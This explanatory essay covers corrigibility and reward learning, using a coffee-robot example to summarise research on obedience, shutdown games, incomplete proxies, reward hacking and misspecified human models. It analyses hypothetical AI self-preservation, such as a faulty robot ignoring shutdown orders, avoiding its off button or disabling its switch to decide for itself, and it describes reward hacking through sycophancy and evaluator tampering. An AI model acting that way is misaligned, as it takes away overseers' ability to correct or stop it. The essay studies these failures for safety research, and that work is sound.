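Suppose the woman orders the best route for her coffee 80% of the time and otherwise orders one that is 5 points worse. A robot that follows every order loses 1 point per trip on average. A robot that has learned her preferences from earlier trips can recognise the bad orders and take the best route anyway.

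Milli and colleagues prove that, with a correct model, the best possible robot never does worse on average than one that follows orders literally. The best robot obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. As it learns, it comes to obey only the orders that are right, here 80% of them. People who make more mistakes eventually gain more from such a robot, but it learns more slowly from their orders.

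### Missing and superfluous features

The proof assumes that the robot has the right features. Suppose it can choose between three routes.

| Route | Length | Distance from the laptop | Distance from her body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.0 m | 20 cm | 10 cm |
| Middle | 1.1 m | 30 cm | 40 cm |
| Long | 1.2 m | 40 cm | 10 cm |

The woman orders the middle route because it keeps hot coffee away from her. The robot measures only length and distance from the laptop, and the middle route is halfway between the others on both. Its score is therefore the average of the other two under any weights, so it can never score higher than both. Since no weights explain her order, the robot takes another route. If it also measured distance from her body, a large enough weight on that feature would explain the order.

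In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots with missing features obeyed less often than they should have and could do worse than a literal follower. Robots with superfluous features obeyed more often than they would have with the correct set, and still did better than a literal follower. An irrelevant feature, such as distance from the fruit bowl, gives the robot another way to explain an order. This flexibility made a missing feature harder to notice with the robot arm, but here it makes the robot more willing to obey while it is still learning. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

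A wrong estimate of how reliable the person is can do less damage. If the robot uses maximum likelihood, the error only scales all the weights by the same factor, so the same action still ranks first. But the error can change which action the robot chooses if it combines the person's orders with prior beliefs, because it then trusts the orders too much or too little relative to those beliefs.

### Falling back on obedience

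Milli and colleagues also propose a way for the robot to detect missing features. A single order is easy to explain, so a robot that uses maximum likelihood should nearly always agree with the first order it receives. The robot always obeys the first ten orders. For each one, it estimates the weights from that order alone and checks whether those weights would have led it to choose the ordered action. If too many orders fail this check, it stops using its own model and obeys from then on.

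In the simulations, this robot did better than an ordinary one when features were missing and equally well when they weren't. Like a low β in the robot arm, a failed check shows that the model fits badly but not what it lacks.

Checking ten orders can fail to detect a missing feature. If the feature makes 20% of her orders impossible to explain, and one unexplained order is enough to trigger the fallback, there is still an 11% chance that all ten pass. Checking 20 orders reduces this to about 1%. The simulated people fitted the noisily rational model, so the experiments don't show how often the check would fail with real people.

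### When the formula for value is wrong

The robot in these models is unsure what the person wants, but it assumes the formula that turns its knowledge into a score is correct. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen when that formula contains a mistake.

In Carey's example, a risky action is worth $2 - 52\theta$ points and a safe one is worth 1. The person knows $\theta$, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the robot tries to infer it from her orders. In 10% of cases, a programming error changes the minus sign to a plus. If $\theta$ is 1, the risky action loses 50 points, but the faulty robot values it at 54.

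This robot carries on when the person orders it to shut down. Under its formula, the risky action beats shutting down whether $\theta$ is 0 or 1, so it can only treat her order as a mistake. This happens in 5% of cases and lowers the average score by 2.5 points. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, the average is 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05 points.

Carey chose these numbers to show that the incentive to obey can vanish. With the same losses, the average would be positive if the chance of a sign error were below about 6%, so the example doesn't show how often the incentive would vanish. Carey argues more broadly that people need a shutdown button most when something else has gone wrong, so the button shouldn't depend on an error-free prior and reward formula.

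A hard-coded response to shutdown orders helps, but only if the robot can't avoid receiving them.

| Change to the robot | What the faulty robot does | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ignores the shutdown order | Negative |
| Hard-coded shutdown | Shuts down when told | 0.9 |
| Hard-coded shutdown, with a way around the button | Avoids the button | Negative |
| Large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a correct robot | 0 |
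| Shutting down earns as much as carrying on, and avoiding the button costs a little | Shuts down when told | Positive |
| Shutting down earns as much as carrying on, and avoiding the button gains a little | Avoids the button | Negative |

To get the 0.9 points, the person orders the safe action and then a shutdown. A correct robot takes the safe action and earns 1 point, while a faulty one heads for the risky action and has to shut down. The last two rows use utility indifference, which is meant to leave the robot with no preference about shutdown. Carey points out that a small advantage, such as reusing the button's parts for something else, is enough to defeat this version.

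Carey also describes an error that the fallback on obedience would miss. Suppose the robot's software has a single action, "put the cup down", for both putting it on a coaster and putting it on the woman's notes, and the robot always performs it by using the notes. She orders it ten times to use the coaster, and each time the robot records that she chose "put the cup down", just as it predicted. Its model appears perfect, so it stops deferring to her and starts putting the cup on her notes. If the robot couldn't distinguish shutting down from another action, it could ignore shutdown orders permanently.

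### A machine that has learned all it can

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about the person's wishes only from whether she presses the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raises a similar objection, called the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the objection and records an exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, a co-author of both the off-switch and obedience papers.

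Suppose the coffee robot can read the papers before deciding whether to throw them away. If the woman errs 10% of the time, waiting for her is worth 2.34 points. Disabling the switch, reading the papers and making the right decision is worth 2.8 points, minus any points the robot loses by reading. The robot therefore prefers this option if reading loses it less than 0.46 points. Once it has read them, deferring to her would only expose it to her mistakes. It can foresee this before reading, so it already has a reason to protect itself from being switched off.

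If the robot's model is correct, its user ends up with a tidy table and her notes. But the robot could learn everything it can and still settle on the wrong goal. In Astral Codex Ten's example, an AI considers three theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips and yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and people rush to switch it off.

That leaves two theories. If the AI guesses, it has a 50% chance of being right. If it lets people switch it off, they will pursue their real goals, which might achieve more than half of what it values. But it can do better by staying on, finding out that people prefer red and filling the universe with red paperclips. It is uncertain only about which of several wrong goals to pursue, so resolving that uncertainty helps no one.

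*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* connects this argument with Carey's. Suppose an AI is convinced that a man loves vanilla ice cream. When he begs for chocolate, it may decide he is embarrassed by his plain tastes and serve vanilla anyway.

### Would a wider prior solve this?

Russell replies that a machine should start with a weak prior covering many possible goals. It could become certain of something as terrible as the paperclip goal only if the prior had ruled out everything better. Even if the prior excludes the exact truth, it might include a goal that gives people 99.9% of the value they could have had, which is probably far more than they would achieve unaided. He adds that "keep observing" is also an action, so the machine should ask first unless it is sure observing is harmless.

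Yudkowsky answers that a machine stops investigating when gathering more evidence is no longer worthwhile, which can happen well before it is certain. He believes any learning rule people can currently state would leave the machine far from human values at that point. Astral Codex Ten doesn't take a side but suggests the dispute depends on whether an AI could end up with a wrong model that people can't correct.

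A wider prior makes this less likely, as superfluous features did in Milli and colleagues' simulations. But even if the prior includes the truth, people's choices may not reveal it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) calls this an "inference ceiling". Suppose a robot thinks the woman is equally likely to want coffee only at the table or to be happy with it at either the table or the sofa. If she always makes a best choice, picking at random among ties, then seeing her sit at the table once raises the probability that she wants it only there to just 67%. If sitting at the table were her only best choice under both hypotheses, the probability would stay at 50% however often she sat there.

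Russell's 99.9% refers to the value people get after the machine has optimised the goal. A goal that fits people's past behaviour can still yield much less value than that once a machine optimises it, as average speed did in the traffic task. Carey also argues that reasoning about every possible goal and world is computationally infeasible, so designers will have to use approximations, which can introduce errors.

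It is also unclear how to give a modern AI this kind of uncertainty. Astral Codex Ten notes that gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, has no obvious place to specify it. Russell objects that this applies only to systems based on deep learning, and that future systems could combine deep learning with methods that are easier to program.

### Obedience that doesn't depend on the learned goal

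Another response is to make the machine's obedience independent of what it has learned about people's wishes. Carey proposes a small, simple module that checks for shutdown commands and overrides everything else. Engineers could rigorously verify its code. The rest of the system must have no incentive to remove or ignore the module, and ideally should have a slight incentive to keep it.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) addresses the incentives by ranking the machine's goals in strict order. Obeying commands and keeping the off switch working rank above doing the task, so the machine uses task reward only to choose between options that are equally good on the higher goals. In Carey's example, the 54 points the faulty robot expects could never outweigh an order to shut down.

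Other proposals also do not rely on uncertainty about the goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes one by Thornley, in which a machine has no preference between runs of different lengths and therefore no reason to prolong its own run. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a way to modify any goal so that a machine pursuing it accepts changes to the goal. It also points out that the off-switch result requires a machine that already tries to serve a person's wishes, and building one is an unsolved problem.

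These approaches reduce reliance on a correct reward model, but other parts of the machine still have to work. A robot that puts keeping its off switch working above its task has to predict which actions would disable the switch. If its world model doesn't include that coffee damages electronics, it could put a leaking cup on the remote control that switches it off and predict no conflict with its goals. It could also fail to recognise an order, as in the example with the coaster. Still, engineers can test whether a switch works far more easily than whether a robot has correctly learned what someone values.

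A strictly obedient machine also can't correct people's mistakes. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) defines deference to include cases where the machine thinks it understands better than the person, but warns that too much deference could lead to catastrophic errors. Milli and colleagues favour robots that eventually judge for themselves when to follow orders, but say that robots should err on the side of obedience for now.

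Carey's hard-coded robot is a compromise, since it always obeys shutdown orders but otherwise acts on what it has learned. Suppose the woman orders a bad route on 20% of trips and wrongly stops the robot on 1%, and each mistake loses 5 points. A robot that obeys every order loses an average of 1.05 points per trip to her mistakes. A robot that has learned her preferences correctly and obeys only her orders to stop loses 0.05. If it has learned them wrongly, she can still stop it when she notices the problem.

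## How many corrections a high-dimensional model needs

A person can end a bad trip with an off switch, but to give the robot a better goal she has to correct its reward. The number of corrections she needs depends largely on how many things the reward has to represent correctly. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a person who cares about more things than she can include in a robot's goal.

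### What happens to whatever the goal leaves out

In their model, the world has $L$ attributes, such as how clean the floors are and how healthy the plants are. The person's utility $U$ rises with every attribute. A constraint $C(s) \le 0$ limits which states $s$ are possible. $C$ also rises with every attribute, so the robot eventually has to give up some of one to get more of another. Each attribute $k$ has a minimum, $b_k$. The robot maximizes an incomplete proxy that depends on only $J < L$ of the attributes.

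Suppose a woman's household robot has two hours of battery a day, which it divides between $c$ hours of cleaning and $g$ hours of gardening. Her utility is $U = \ln c + \ln g$, so she loses a lot if either task gets almost no time. She gives the robot a goal that includes only cleaning.

| Cleaning (hours) | Gardening (hours) | Proxy, $\ln c$ | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.69 | −0.29 |
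| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.64 | −1.66 |
| 1.99 | 0.01 | 0.69 | −3.92 |

Optimisation helps at first, because the floors needed more attention. Beyond an equal split it lowers true utility, and the last step raises the proxy by about 0.05 while lowering true utility by more than 2.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that every incomplete proxy leads to this result exactly when, for every utility level $u$, the possible states worth at least $u$ form a compact set. Here, that means roughly that states far enough away in any direction are either impossible or worth less than $u$. The robot then ends up below any given level of utility, provided that an attribute missing from its goal can fall far enough.

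That proviso matters because if a second battery guaranteed the garden six minutes a day, utility in the example could not fall below about −1.66. The shape of her preferences also matters. If she cared only about total hours, so that $U = c + g$, moving time from the garden to the floors would do no harm.

The condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of attribute $i$ as

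$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i},$$

which is how much utility rises per unit of resources spent on that attribute. For cleaning, it is $1/c$. The condition holds if sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows and tends to zero, if $U$ and $C$ are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and if raising an attribute always uses at least some fixed amount of resources per unit.

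The paper illustrates the theorem with a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Whichever two attributes the proxy included, optimisation eventually lowered utility. But the illustration doesn't quite meet the theorem's conditions. It caps the sum of the squared attributes, and no state within that cap has a utility below −20, so utility cannot fall without limit.

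*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model to agents that care about all the same attributes as people, and finds conditions under which a catastrophic proxy can still exist. In a simpler example from the paper, the proxy's best state is the one people like least. The agent's probabilities fluctuate under weak optimisation, but under strong optimisation nearly all the probability ends up on that state.

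### Revising the goal along the way

A person can also change the goal as the robot works. In the interactive version of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, she looks at the world at regular intervals and either sends a new proxy or switches the robot off. Without further assumptions, this doesn't help her, because a wasteful robot could destroy an hour of gardening to add a second of cleaning. To avoid the worst case, she has to switch it off immediately.

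The researchers therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning it reduces attributes missing from its goal only when doing so improves the ones in it. The woman can then name the $J$ attributes with the highest sensitivity and score them by her true utility, with all other attributes held at their current levels. Within some distance of the current state, any increase in this proxy also increases her true utility.

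With half an hour of cleaning, the sensitivity is 2 for cleaning and 0.67 for gardening, so she names cleaning. Suppose the robot moves 0.1 hours a day from one task to the other. If she checks daily, she can stop it after five days at the equal split, which is the best state possible. If she checks weekly, it reaches 1.2 hours of cleaning before she can stop it, which is slightly too much but still better than the starting split. She then names gardening, and a week later the robot is back to half an hour of cleaning, which undoes the gain. The robot must move slowly enough between checks to stay in the region where the proxy is reliable.

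She must also know how sensitive her utility is to every attribute in the current state, including those she leaves out of the goal. This is easier than writing down her whole utility function in advance, but she still has to notice that the garden is being damaged.

The guarantee can stop holding before the robot reaches the best state. Suppose three tasks get 0.5, 0.5 and 2 hours, and the human can name only one. If she names the first, the robot may take time from the second, which needs it just as much, and leave the third's 2 hours untouched. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that she can reach the best state if she repeatedly names the most and least sensitive attributes and the robot keeps all the others constant. But they acknowledge that it is hard to make a robot avoid affecting a large, unknown set of attributes.

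### Why more features need more corrections

A reward with thousands of features can be wrong in many ways, and each correction addresses few of them. A push on a robot's arm changes the reward's weights along a single direction, and a comparison only shows which side of a hyperplane they lie on. Both leave errors in other directions uncorrected.

A counting argument gives a minimum number of comparisons. Each answer provides at most one bit. If each of $d$ feature weights can take ten values, there are $10^d$ combinations, and identifying the right one takes at least $d \log_2 10$ answers, or about $3.3d$. That is ten answers for three features and 3,322 for 1,000. *On the Sample Complexity of Rank Regression from Pairwise Comparisons* (2021) notes that learning a linear preference model takes at least as many samples as there are features.

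Optimisation makes the remaining errors matter more. Suppose the vector of true weights has length 1, and each learned weight has an independent random error of about 0.1. The robot can produce any behaviour whose feature vector has length 1, and it chooses the one with the highest learned score. The best behaviour is worth 1 point. Now suppose people make 100 corrections, or one per direction if there are fewer than 100 directions, and each correction removes all the error in a new direction.

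| Features | Learned score of the chosen behaviour | Its true value | True value after the corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 3.32 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 10.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The individual weights are equally accurate in every row, but with more features the robot can find behaviour that benefits from many small errors at once. A hundred corrections completely repair the reward with 100 features but make almost no difference to the one with 10,000. Real corrections would help less, because a single comparison can't remove all the error in a direction.

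Random errors like these waste the optimisation, but a systematic error in one number can make it produce the wrong behaviour. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses rewards that give some credit for a step towards the goal. Suppose the coffee robot earns 100 points per delivery and needs 1,000 steps between deliveries, an average of 0.1 points per step. If an engineer adds 5 points for every step the robot spends holding a full cup, it will earn the most by standing at the counter and holding a full cup forever.

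The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes long-windedness, sycophancy and tampering with evaluators as different ways of exploiting the same gap between the proxy and the true objective. Correcting one can leave others available, as when a penalty on length made a language model more overconfident.

### How far neural networks help

A neural reward model can have billions of parameters, but it doesn't need a separate correction for each. Similar inputs share internal calculations, so one correction affects the scores of many behaviours. Gao and colleagues' reward models did clearly better than chance after training on far fewer comparisons than they had parameters.

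*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) gives a guarantee that doesn't directly depend on the number of parameters. With high probability, the share of test pairs that the reward model ranks correctly is at least

$$\Pr\big(|\Delta_{r^*}| \ge k\big) - \frac{c \cdot \text{Complexity}}{k^2\,\lambda_{\text{conn}}}.$$

Here $\Delta_{r^*}$ is the true difference in score between two options, $k$ is any positive margin and $c$ is a constant. The complexity term is larger for more flexible families of reward models and smaller with more data. $\lambda_{\text{conn}}$ measures how well the comparisons connect the options. If people compare kitchen routes only with each other and garden routes only with each other, their answers can't show how kitchen routes rank against garden routes. If 90% of test pairs differ by at least $k$ and the second term is 5%, the model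 ranks at least 85% of pairs correctly.

However, this is an average over a fixed distribution of pairs, and an optimiser searches for the pairs the model gets wrong. Generalisation can also spread a mistake, as when the network in the tomato task learned to reward every visit to a tomato. A correction can spread too little as well. Safety training on chats, for example, left much of a model's misbehaviour on agentic tasks unchanged. Neural networks therefore seem to reduce the number of corrections needed for typical behaviour more than for the behaviour that optimisation finds. These results come from training on whole datasets, so they don't show how far a single correction spreads.

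### When preferences and mistakes look the same

If a person's feedback contains mistakes, the robot has to work out which parts of her behaviour reflect her wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the robot can't do this from behaviour alone.

A person can be modeled as a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into a policy, $\pi = p(R)$. The planner contains all the person's biases and lapses. For any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy, since a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the same policy.

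Suppose the woman always carries her own coffee around the laptop. At least three explanations fit.

| What she wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| To keep the laptop dry | She chooses the best route for her goal |
| To spill coffee on the laptop | She chooses the worst route for her goal |
| Nothing in particular | She follows a fixed habit |

A robot can often resolve ambiguity about a reward by watching a rational person in new situations. But if the robot assumes nothing about how rational the person is, different explanations of her behaviour can predict the same actions in every situation. The robot also has no safe policy, because whichever one it follows, some possible reward would make its loss at least half the largest loss any policy could cause.

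Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't reliably distinguish a reward from its negative. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner $p$ and the reward $R$. If a program describes $(p, R)$, a slightly longer one describes $(-p, -R)$. Explanations like the fixed habit are among the simplest, because they need little more than a description of the behaviour.

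These results assume a reasonable programming language, because someone could design one that makes the right explanation very short. The researchers also argue that a realistic account of a person is more complex than the fixed habit, but their argument is informal and ends in a conjecture.

The noisily rational model has the same symmetry. It multiplies the reward by $\beta$, so reversing the sign of both leaves every probability unchanged. Engineers avoid the problem by assuming that $\beta$ is positive, which means that people tend to choose what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because no observation could establish them. Spoken corrections also require the robot to assume that people usually mean what they say. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a robot given a few normative assumptions could infer the rest from data, because people make them about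 one another all the time and their judgements often agree.

### Small errors in the model of the person

Engineers who assume that people are roughly rational still have to get the details right. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that a model of a perfectly rational person tolerates essentially no misspecification. The noisily rational model tolerates more. Skalse and Abate proved that a wrong value of $\beta$ does not change how the inferred reward ranks policies.

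Other errors can do much more damage. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between the inferred and true rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0 the two rewards rank all policies identically, at 1 they rank them in opposite orders, and at 0.5 they are nearly unrelated.

An arbitrarily small error in the observed behaviour can provably produce a distance of 1. For example, if the woman barely cares which mug she uses, she might pick the blue one 50.1% of the time. If the robot records 49.9%, it infers the opposite preference and always brings the other mug. She loses very little, but the distance is still 1 because it doesn't measure how strongly she cares.

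A wrong discount rate can be more serious. The discount rate $\gamma$ is how much a reward one step later is worth compared with the same reward now. Take any function $\Phi$ of the state and add

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. A person with discount rate $\gamma$ behaves the same with or without this term, because each step's addition cancels against the next. For a robot with a different rate $\gamma'$, the cancellation leaves $(\gamma - \gamma')\,\Phi(s')$ at every step.

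Suppose the woman's discount rate is 0.98, the robot's is 0.99, and $\Phi$ is 1,000 at the sofa and 0 elsewhere. Two rewards that fit her behaviour equally well then differ by 10 points every time the robot reaches the sofa. Since $\Phi$ can be arbitrarily large, even a tiny error in the discount rate can be unsafe. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for errors in the transition probabilities, so a slightly wrong world model can lead the robot to infer a badly wrong reward. For both kinds of error, the worst-case distance is at least 0.5.

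These are worst cases, and one pair of badly behaved rewards is enough to break the guarantee. Limiting the rewards the robot considers, for example by ruling out huge values for the sofa, might avoid such pairs, as long as the true reward is still included.

Skalse and Abate also question the more hopeful result in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They object that rewards with opposite rankings can be close under the paper's distance measure. They add that many of its results need a technical condition that the paper doesn't show to be typical.

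### A claimed limit for biased feedback

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, an unreviewed working paper, tries to calculate how many answers a learner needs when feedback is biased. A fraction $\alpha$ of situations are hard, and in the rest each answer is a coin toss. There are two possible worlds, which disagree about the best action in the hard situations. If $V$ is the value lost by acting for the wrong world and $\varepsilon$ is how far answers in hard situations depart from 50%, the claim is that after $n$ queries any learner can lose at least

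$$\frac{V}{4}\,e^{-n\alpha\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = 4\varepsilon\,\mathrm{atanh}(2\varepsilon).$$

The proposed remedy is a "calibration oracle", a source that flags the hard situations. With it, Gaikwad claims, the learner can reduce the expected loss to $\eta$ with

$$\frac{1}{2\alpha\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{V}{\eta}$$

queries. The paper's subtitle is *Why the Gap Always Wins*, but the first formula falls to zero as answers accumulate.

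The formulas also don't show that the oracle reduces the number of queries. Suppose 5% of situations are hard, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and the target is 1% of $V$. The lower bound would allow a learner without the oracle to reach the target after 794 queries, while the method with the oracle takes 4,605. A flag could still save people time, because the learner would look through about 4,605 situations but ask only about the roughly 230 hard ones.

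The set-up has a more serious problem. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, answers in hard situations favour the better action 60% of the time in the first world and the worse action 60% of the time in the second. If there are two actions, the better one in the first world is the worse one in the second, so the answers favour the same action 60% of the time in both worlds, and no number of answers can distinguish them, with or without the oracle.

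The proof doesn't account for this because it gives the two worlds different answer probabilities, which would be right if raters were honest but noisy. The bound therefore applies to random mistakes. To overcome a shared bias, the learner needs to know the direction of the bias or get some answers from a trustworthy source, such as raters who check the facts. Even honest, careful raters may not provide enough information, because comparisons don't always reveal which option is best on average when people's needs differ.

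### Making the problem smaller

A high-dimensional model may need fewer corrections if most of its features don't matter. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025) shows that with $d$ features, the estimation error after $n$ comparisons is generally of order $d/n$, but can fall to order $(k/n)\log(d/k)$ if only $k$ of the features matter. If five of 1,000 features matter, the same accuracy takes about 38 times fewer comparisons, ignoring constants.

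The robot doesn't need to know in advance which five features matter, but the estimator that achieves this rate has to find the best of more than eight trillion possible sets of five. The saving also depends on the other 995 weights being zero. If the robot drops a feature whose weight is small but not zero, it has an incomplete proxy, like the goal that left out the garden. Starting from a hand-written reward also reduces what people have to teach, though the regret bound for reward repair still grows with the number of features.

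Better questions also reduce the number of answers needed. Suppose the robot must learn, to within 1 cm, how close to the laptop it may carry the cup, and the answer lies between 0 and 100 cm. It needs seven answers if it always asks about the middle of the remaining range, but about 200 if it asks about distances at random. Good questions can approach but not exceed one bit per answer, so the reward with 1,000 features would still take at least 3,322 answers.

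The most informative questions can also be the hardest to answer. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) explains that the number of comparisons needed depends on both the margin between the options and how well the comparisons connect them. By the last question about the laptop, the woman is judging a difference of a centimetre or two, so her answer may be close to random.

The remaining option is to optimise less. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several papers that suggest this when the objective may be wrong. Stopping early works if someone knows when to stop, but the overoptimisation curves for language models show that the proxy keeps rising after true quality has peaked, so the proxy alone can't be used to choose the stopping point.

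Another possibility is to let the robot vary only what people have checked. In the example with 1,000 features and 100 corrections, the unrestricted robot expected 3.16 points and achieved 0.32. If it varied only the 100 corrected directions, and the true weights were spread evenly over all 1,000, it would still achieve about 0.32, and its learned score would also be 0.32. The woman could then believe the robot's prediction without losing any points. To get closer to the full 1 point, she would have to check more directions.
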